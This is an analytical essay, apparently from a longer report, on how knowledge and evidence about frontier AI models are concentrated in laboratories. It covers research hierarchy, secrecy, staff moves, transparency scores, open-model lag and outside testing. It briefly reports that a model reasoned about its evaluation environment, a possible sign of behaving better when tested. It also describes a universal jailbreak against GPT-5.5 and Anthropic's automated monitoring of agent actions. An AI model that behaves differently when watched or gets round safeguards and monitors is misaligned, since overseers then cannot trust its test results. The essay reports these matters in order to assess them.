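Chen called taste "a little bit overrated" in June, though later in the same interview he said that what sets researchers apart is how often they are pointed in the right direction. He advises newcomers to replicate papers they admire. When he tried in 2018 to reproduce the training curves of published image models exactly, he learned techniques "that people don't really talk about". Collins found that written accounts of the laser lacked this kind of knowledge.

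Chen had also said in December that the field is shallow. He thought a newcomer could get close to the frontier by spending three to six months reproducing one project, such as DeepMind's system for playing Atari games, though he granted that the field had gained some depth in recent years. If he is right, tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than the sapphire case suggests. But someone who replicates a paper has a published method to follow and a known result to aim at, so outsiders cannot practise this way on methods that a laboratory keeps secret.

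At the company, new researchers learn from senior ones, who also judge them. Chen described managers listening to a newcomer's ideas and checking them against their own intuition. He said it is usually clear after six months to a year who will have the most impact. Code review can teach the same judgement one change at a time, because a senior engineer's comments show a junior which risks the senior engineer noticed. Old messages and write-ups of failed experiments can show why colleagues gave up on an idea. How much juniors learn by each route is unknown.

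Selecting people whose intuition matches the manager's can also pass on the manager's blind spots. Chen seems aware of this danger. He said that some of OpenAI's best researchers have many ideas, most of them bad, but produce an excellent one just as he begins to doubt whether they are worth it.

Good documentation can replace some of this apprenticeship. Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the Tülu approach, which took more than 20 people to develop. He also estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating extensively documented work. These are one participant's estimates. Lambert also thinks some information will always stay in silos because the best employees hold so much of the know-how.

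### Steering from above and below

Chen describes OpenAI's research as a meritocracy in which the managers are often the people who did the best research in the past, so others take their enthusiasm for an idea seriously. He also says that a researcher can change the company's plans with "cold hard evidence", and that several core projects began this way. But producing that evidence takes compute, and the same managers who need convincing allocate the compute.

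The history of OpenAI's reasoning models shows that hierarchy can protect a risky project as well as block one. These models, beginning with o1, work through a problem at length before answering. Chen said that when the project began, colleagues asked why the company should try something new when its existing methods worked so well. Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, were among those who believed in the idea, and it took a lot of steering to get the rest of the company behind it.

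Jerry Tworek, who led the reasoning work, later wanted to pursue continuous learning, in which a model learns from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, who disagreed with his approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years. He told the podcast Core Memory that he had found it hard to keep doing high-risk work at OpenAI, and that the large AI companies had become conservative.

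Chen rejected the wider criticism. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of bottom-up projects. His claim and the complaints could both be true, because researchers can start hundreds of projects themselves within a direction set by leadership. OpenAI has not published compute figures by project, which would help settle the matter. It is also unclear whether Pachocki was wrong, since someone has to refuse most requests and even talented researchers can be confident in ideas that turn out to be mistaken.

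The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, also found strong direction from the top in OpenAI's earlier years. In *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an interview with Brodsky, she says Sutskever was convinced that a large enough neural network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, saw scale as the fastest route to dominance, and Greg Brockman, the president, worked on the engineering. But the leaders could not pass on the know-how needed to reach that scale. Hao says nobody had trained a model across 10,000 chips before, so the engineers had to work out how as they went along.

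Much less is known about the other companies. Lambert thinks that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team all have a bottom-up culture, meaning that leaders learn what is possible from the people training the models. Google took the longest to develop one, after reorganisations and muddled launches. Meta, with its long gaps between releases, seemed to him to be still trying to develop one. He infers much of this from how quickly the companies released good models. This is weak evidence, because a company with enough compute might do so despite a bad culture.

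### Checking a result inside the hierarchy

A junior researcher who doubts a senior colleague's result needs access to the evidence, compute to rerun the experiment, and a manager who will listen. Chen's remarks about evidence concern the manager's willingness to listen. He also said that OpenAI's philosophy is to separate the teams that write tests from the teams that improve models, so that the test writers have an incentive to make the tests hard. This separation helps with checking, but it does not extend to Chen and Pachocki, who manage the research effort and also steer what the tests should cover.

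According to Lambert, leaders who don't listen may order a team to follow a technical decision that experiments do not support, or refuse to release a model until it includes the results they asked for. He says the unsupported decisions sometimes work because so many techniques do. This makes bad decisions harder to recognise, since a model can turn out well even if the leader was wrong about the reason.

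Even senior staff lack some evidence. Hao says OpenAI does not always know what is in its own training data, because there is too much to check by hand. If test questions are in the data, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, and a colleague who reruns the test will get the same misleading score.

Safety staff have also had trouble getting compute. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured as of July 2023 to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller share of the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. The team was never told, for instance, whether it meant 20 per cent each year for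 four years or 5 per cent a year.

Anthropic has since reported that, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's compute for AI research and about 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company calls these figures conservative, because it counted as capability work any work that helped safety and capability equally. One week chosen by the company is a small sample. The figures also do not show whether safety researchers could examine a training run before managers decided to scale it up.

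It is equally unclear how much OpenAI's safety staff see of such decisions. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shut down its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and had assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that it had research leaders for each subject, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Safety staff who work in other teams might learn of decisions earlier, but they would also be judging the work of close colleagues.

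Compartmentalisation makes all such checking harder. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, describes OpenAI's "tenting" system, under which only people "read in" to a project can see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used tenting for o1 and reportedly tightened security further after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025 that had allegedly learned from ChatGPT's outputs. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting walls off even senior staff from one another. One insider told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though the company later began giving people the access they needed for one project without opening others to them.

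Both outlets report slower collaboration as a result. Neither counts missed errors or repeated experiments, and a company would struggle to do so, because a team without access to another team's work does not know which experiments it is repeating. An invented example shows how limiting the number of readers could let more mistakes through. Suppose that each colleague who reads a result has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a certain mistake, independently of the others. The chance that everyone misses it is 59 per cent (0.9^5) with five readers and about 4 per cent with 30. The gain from extra readers would be smaller in practice, because colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

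Secrecy can also change how colleagues treat one another. Chen worked in high-frequency trading before joining OpenAI in 2018, and he recalls that a trader's first instinct after discovering something was to keep it from as many people as possible, "because your knowledge is what gives you your worth". He recalls that people didn't trust each other much, even within the same firm. Tenting has a different purpose, but it also makes access to knowledge a sign of status.

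### Keeping research models inside the company

If AI systems take over more of the research, access to those systems becomes as important as access to colleagues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves.

The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. They found ten participants through personal networks and recommendations, and the rest through published papers and conference workshops. The interviews were anonymous, which probably made current employees more candid, but readers cannot tell which company a participant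 knows about. A single author developed the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions for the main counts.

Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer about release, ten expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 participants expecting such systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments". This broader wording may explain the difference. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, but not necessarily from government agencies.

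| Expectation | Reason | Interviews that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep internal | Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Keep internal | Compute is scarce and worth more in the company's own research | 10 |
| Keep internal | Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Release | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Release | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Release | Some companies' business or culture favours openness | 6 |
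| Release | Customers in other fields would find valuable uses | 4 |
| Release | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

The main disagreement is about money. One former employee of a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would do better to use the compute itself than to sell it to customers for less than ten times its cost. A startup founder replied, in effect, that companies must raise another $20 billion every year and can do so only by showing growing revenue.

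A PhD student in the study expected companies to train a large model, keep it in-house, and use it to train smaller models for sale. Outsiders could then test the smaller models as much as they liked without learning what the large one could do. Anthropic's unreleased models of 2026 are consistent with this prediction so far, but they are also consistent with a delay of a few months before release.

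The study also found that staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path towards automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed this difference to staff having seen first-hand how fast the field had moved and how often sceptics had been wrong. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Insiders' greater confidence may therefore reflect better evidence, self-selection or commercial incentives.

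A researcher at one of the companies said that its leaders raise worries about AI improving itself and encourage staff to think about them. This suggests open discussion of a general question, but raising a worry about the future of AI is easier than telling a manager that his result is wrong.

### When agents do the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure that estimates how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

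Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. Claude's share had risen very fast, though reports differ slightly on the starting point. Mint gives less than 1 per cent in February, The Business Times gives 1 per cent in March, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that the share was effectively nothing at the start of the year.

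Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. An engineer who silently decides to let a training run continue leaves little trace in them, so the index could miss some of the most skilled human work. Outsiders also cannot check the ratings without the records.

The share of work that AI leads is a different quantity from the speed of research. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people did, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

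1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

With f = 0.26 and s = 10, the factor is about 1.3. Even if that quarter of the work took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.35. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if people spend a lot of time correcting its output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case of Amdahl's law, because human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

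Asking staff how much AI helps them has not given a reliable answer either. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted from its earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. For the same reason, the absence of AL5 work in the index is only limited reassurance.

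Agents also change who learns about mistakes. About 30,000 were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screens every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes around 50 of them to people. Staff also see agents' mistakes in their ordinary work, but only software reviews the rest of the flagged transcripts. When an agent's experiment fails, the only record may be a log, whereas a junior would once have discussed the failure with a colleague.

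*Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), a summary of a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, reports that they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their tasks, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and that some worried about losing skills. AI can increasingly take over replication, the exercise that Chen recommends for developing taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Rerunning supplied code is easier than rebuilding a method from a paper, as Chen did, but a junior who delegates both will get less practice.

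Whether know-how spreads or becomes more concentrated depends on the kind of know-how. Skill in carrying out experiments is moving into AI systems, some of which the companies sell, while people still seem to choose most of the experiments. Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student's reason was that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

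If AI acquires that judgement too, the theoretical case for central control becomes stronger. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic depend on researchers who can leave, and the few who rank projects and approve large runs have the broadest view of what the others have learned.

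## What publications, staff moves and rivals' catching up show

Researchers who leave a laboratory take some of its knowledge with them, and their moves are often public. Outsiders can also see what the laboratories publish and how long rivals take to match their models. None of this evidence depends on an insider's willingness to talk, so it is a useful check on the accounts of managers and former staff. But it is indirect, because a list of papers does not show what a company held back, and a rival can catch up without having learned anything from the leader.

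### Scores for disclosure

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover the resources that went into a company's main model, such as data and compute, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens after release. A company's score is the number of indicators on which it has published enough information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

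The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The latest fall probably overstates the change in transparency. For 2025, the team left only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. It also added four companies that scored badly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

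Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, with OpenAI losing 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its report from public documents. The drop in participation matters for the scores because in 2024 companies had used these reports to disclose new information.

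The table gives the percentage of available points that six developers earned on selected topics in 2025, with the average for all 13 companies.

| Topic (number of indicators) | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | DeepSeek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data (12) | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 31 |
| Size and contents of the data (5) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
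| Compute (9) | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 44 | 26 |
| Risks (5) | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 37 |
| Release (8) | 75 | 88 | 50 | 63 | 50 | 63 | 69 |
| Rules for users (5) | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 69 |

Companies disclose most about what customers may do with a model and least about how they built it. Only three of the 13 companies, none of them a frontier laboratory, published an organisation chart for the people who worked on their model. Twelve reported tests of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so memorised answers may have raised some of the scores.

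IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. But IBM, which estimates that its model cost $10 million to build, has less to lose by explaining its methods than a company whose methods rivals want to copy. Wan and colleagues point out that companies disclose least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. They suggest copyright lawsuits and competition as reasons, though they think the wide spread of scores shows that companies also have a choice.

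The score is also limited because companies earn points for making statements, whether or not anyone has verified them. A company can even earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the models that its editors consider notable each year. Industry produced more than 90 per cent of those released in 2025, and the most capable were also the least transparent. According to a summary by Fudan University, developers released 80 of the year's 95 notable models without their training code and made only four fully open-source. Stanford HAI also reports a fall in transparency, but its figures come from the Transparency Index, so they are not independent confirmation.

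### An embargo and a peer review

AI laboratories once shared methods mainly through scientific papers. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors built their products on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the story came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

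Under the new rules, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early on what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. However, the company could publish most of its work and still hold back the few results that competitors most want.

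Selective publication can also mislead readers about the results that do appear. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models did badly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. For example, a company might compare its model with a rival's on 20 tasks, win 12 and withhold six of the eight losses. Even if every published result were accurate, readers would see 12 wins in 14 comparisons, or 86 per cent, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

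Google was also slow to document Gemini 2.5 Pro that year. It released a six-page model card, its version of a system card, three weeks after making the model available to the public as a preview. British lawmakers complained in August that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind defended its conduct. No later change to DeepMind's publication rules seems to have become public.

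DeepSeek put R1, a reasoning model with open weights, through peer review, which is unusual for a developer of leading models. It released R1 in January 2025, and the journal *Nature* published the reviewed paper in September. Eight outside experts examined the paper, and *Nature* printed their reports with DeepSeek's responses.

Reviewers of the DeepSeek R1 paper could judge whether it clearly described its method, which relies mainly on automated reinforcement learning, and whether the experiments supported its claims. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can also rerun the tests, including a mathematics competition on which DeepSeek reported a score of 86.7 per cent. According to Particle News' *Nature publishes DeepSeek R1 paper detailing $294,000 training and H800 cluster*, the review led to new sections on safety tests and on keeping test questions out of the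 training data.

Readers can check some of the new detail with simple arithmetic. DeepSeek put the training cost at about $294,000 and said the final run used 512 processors for 80 hours, or 40,960 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that run would have cost about $82,000, so the total must include a good deal of other work. The $294,000 excludes the cost of the base model from which DeepSeek made R1, so it is far below the cost of building such a model from nothing.

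The training data remained largely unavailable. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in documents released with the study, DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying other models' reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web. Without the data, nobody can confirm the claim about copying. If another team got similar results with the same recipe, that would show that DeepSeek did not need to copy, but it could still have done so.

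In the Transparency Index, R1 earned one of five points for the size and contents of its data and none for monitoring after release. The researchers did their first scoring before the *Nature* version came out, so the total of 32 may miss some of the information the reviewers obtained. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, whose author had written a critical review of the R1 study, asks what standards to use in judging a large model that its makers present as a scientific achievement. Journals have no settled answer, and they are slow. About eight months passed between R1's release and the reviewed paper, and by then DeepSeek had replaced the original model with an updated version.

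### What departing staff take with them

Competition for researchers became unusually intense in 2025, when Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new superintelligence laboratory. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers. In a memo that Wired published, Mark Chen told OpenAI's researchers that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something.

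The venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through online profiles, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These ratios indicate where people wanted to work, but the profiles do not show what they knew, and one person who helped choose a data mixture could matter more than 20 who maintained the website.

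DeepMind lost people of the first kind in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for the protein-structure system AlphaFold2, went to Anthropic, as did his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes worries among DeepMind's London staff that work was moving to Google's base in California, though a Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting. DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Anthropic could already read the AlphaFold papers, so hiring three of their authors suggests that it expected something from them that the papers do not contain, although it may also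 have wanted their reputations or more good researchers.

Employment contracts slow this movement in some places. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually resign and start at a rival within weeks. English courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had terms that kept them from rivals for up to a year while Google continued to pay them. Methods in this field can become outdated in a few months, so a researcher's knowledge of current projects loses much of its value over a year away, while their general judgement loses much less.

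Trade-secret law in both places limits what people may use in a new job. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Employees may take their general skills and experience with them but not a company's secrets, and most American courts treat memorising a file's contents the same as copying the file.

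An engineer who is good at spotting an unhealthy training run can therefore use that skill anywhere, but she is not allowed to reproduce her old employer's exact data proportions from memory. Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. Under the commentary on the model law that most US states have adopted, a trade secret can include the knowledge that a process does not work. Yet an engineer cannot forget that a method failed, and her new colleagues may not notice that she never suggests it. The federal statute gives her some protection, because a court can restrict her new job only with evidence that she threatens to misuse what she knows.

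A suit by xAI against OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove such misuse. In September 2025 xAI alleged that OpenAI had recruited its employees to obtain source code and other secrets of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) quotes her remark that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI then asked for six months to investigate, but Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

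The amended complaint centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed it too, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot refile the case (Konduparty, 2026). Lin's reasoning protects ordinary recruitment. She held that asking new employees to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025) lists that dismissal as the latest development.

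Lin decided only that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used any secrets. Her decision leaves open the possibility that secrets had moved. To allege more, xAI would have needed to know what happened inside OpenAI. The number of successful suits is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge leaks, because it leaves out knowledge that people carry lawfully and theft that the victim cannot trace.

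### How far open models trail

If companies' secrets gave them a lasting advantage, rivals would take a long time to match their models. Epoch AI estimates this delay by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

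"Not significantly better" is a generous standard for the open models. Epoch AI reruns its calculation many times on resampled test scores and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the reruns. Under a stricter standard, where the open model's best estimate must be higher, the lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored on its release five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so some newer closed models were not clearly better than it.

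The average difference in score was 8 points. OpenAI's models took more than eight months to gain about that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A reader who hears only "four months" may well picture a smaller difference.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests, and its results suggest that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's figure would give a lag of up to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

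By contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from China, matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. Interconnects adds that such comparisons use simple, standard setups instead of the coding harnesses for which developers train their models. The measured gaps may therefore differ from those that users see. Most of these estimates fall between about three and eight months.

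All of them start the clock at public release, while a company's own staff can use a model earlier. Suppose that they have it for r months before release, and that an open model matches it four months after release. The staff's lead over people who rely on open models is then

lead = r + 4 months.

If r is three, the lead is seven months, or nine by Epoch AI's stricter standard. Companies rarely publish r, but Anthropic's unreleased models show that it is not zero. If a company never releases a model, there is no release date to count from, and the lead lasts until somebody else builds one as good.

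The open developer's staff also use their model before the public gets it. If they have it for q months, the two companies are r + 4 − q months apart. If r and q are both three, insiders at the closed company are seven months ahead of publicly available open models but only four months ahead of insiders at the open company. Academics and other outsiders without access to either company's internal models are the furthest behind.

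Rivals can catch up without any secrets leaking, so the lag is not a reliable measure of how long secrets take to leak. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but its developer learns little about the data, methods and failed experiments behind the original. Distillation usually can't begin until the stronger model is released, so a lab can delay it by keeping the model internal.

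Rivals also make the same discoveries independently. They read the same papers, and they learn from the release of a successful model that its approach, or something like it, can work. If a leading company finds a method in January and keeps it secret, a rival that would have found it in May anyway produces a four-month lag with no leak. A rival that would have needed another year, but hires someone in April who already knows the method, might produce the same lag. The index cannot distinguish the two cases. The lag can also be long even when the method has leaked completely, if the rival has to wait for processors.

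Given these numbers, open models may already have matched the system described in a strategic paper by the time DeepMind's six-month embargo ends, so the paper may no longer help competitors much. It can still help anyone who wants to check the original claim, though they get it six months late.

### Companies, people or compute

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, published with its scores, suggest that processors alone do not explain who is ahead. Kimi K2.5, trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, scored 148.2 in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than 11 times as many. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 with perhaps 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative, and none of the three figures includes the compute used for experiments beforehand. Even so, a follower seems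 able to reach a given level with far less compute than the leader used, because it knows better methods, learns from the leader's outputs, or both.

Compute matters more for making a discovery first than for catching up. Chen's remark that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for the models it releases fits this, since a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. According to the Stanford report, AI computing power has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. Companies that cannot keep up will have fewer chances to make their own discoveries, however good their researchers are.

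Meta already had plenty of processors when it began recruiting researchers in 2025. Its new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, scored 155.1 in April 2026, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro from the month before. That is consistent with researchers carrying valuable know-how to a new employer. But it is one case, and Meta also spent heavily on data and computing during those months, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the result came from the new staff.

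The measures disagree most about DeepSeek. By its disclosure score of 32, DeepSeek is secretive, yet anyone can download R1 and examine its internals, and eight reviewers questioned the paper about it. IBM, by contrast, documents almost everything about a model that is not at the frontier. The measures disagree because a developer can share documents, weights and ability separately. Weights let an outsider study what a model does, but they do not reveal what the developer trained it on or which tests it failed during development.

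Know-how about building models therefore looks only loosely concentrated. Much of it seems to reach other well-funded companies within months, partly through people who change jobs. Companies hold evidence about their particular models much more tightly. If an open model matches Claude's score on an index, outsiders gain a comparable model to experiment on, but this does not help them judge whether Anthropic's tests of Claude were sound. The records of those tests stay on the company's servers, and an employee who leaves may not lawfully take them.

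## Tests of laboratories' claims from outside

Outsiders who cannot see a company's records can still ask its model questions and study the answers. Most outside evidence about frontier models comes from such tests, usually in the form of a score. The score depends on the model and on choices that testers and companies make, and these choices sometimes affect the score more than the difference between two rival models does.

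### What outputs can establish

A model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or different tools. To confirm a company's claim that its model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a tester needs to see it do so only a few times, on flaws that nobody has published. Testers cannot prove that a model is unable to help someone build a weapon, however many conversations they have with it, though a single conversation can show that it can help.

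Repeated failures to get a forbidden answer limit how often the model is likely to give one under the conditions tested. The chance of seeing no forbidden answer in n tries, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5 per cent when the rate p is about 3/n. A tester who sees none in 300 tries can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. That still allows for thousands of forbidden answers in a million similar requests. Attackers also search for wording that works instead of asking at random. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after six hours of expert work.

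The tester also has to assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, it observed the model reasoning a good deal about the evaluation environment.

### Model version and effort

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. It found that the model beat all its human experts on fixed sets of biology questions, but its results were less conclusive on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Switching off the filter was the right choice for measuring the model's knowledge, but the results do not show how much of that knowledge a member of the public could extract.

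The UK institute tested the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer reports that the institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final version. The safeguards may have been sound, but the institute had tested a different version from the one OpenAI launched.

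Even after release, a product's name may not identify the model that answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. An academic who tried to measure Opus 5.5's cyber skills through an ordinary account would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8. The score would be a fair guide to what customers can do with the product, but a poor guide to what Anthropic's staff can do with the model.

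Customers can also set how much effort Opus 5.5 puts into reasoning. At the lowest setting it caught 72 per cent of known bugs in one customer's code reviews, while its predecessor, Opus 5, caught 56 per cent at high effort. On the same customer's consulting analysis, low effort did as well as higher effort while producing half the output. These figures come from a testimonial, so they are weak evidence about the model. But they suggest that effort can matter a lot on one task and hardly at all on another, which makes a score hard to interpret unless the tester reports the setting.

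### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the best frontier model at less than 1 per cent when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July.

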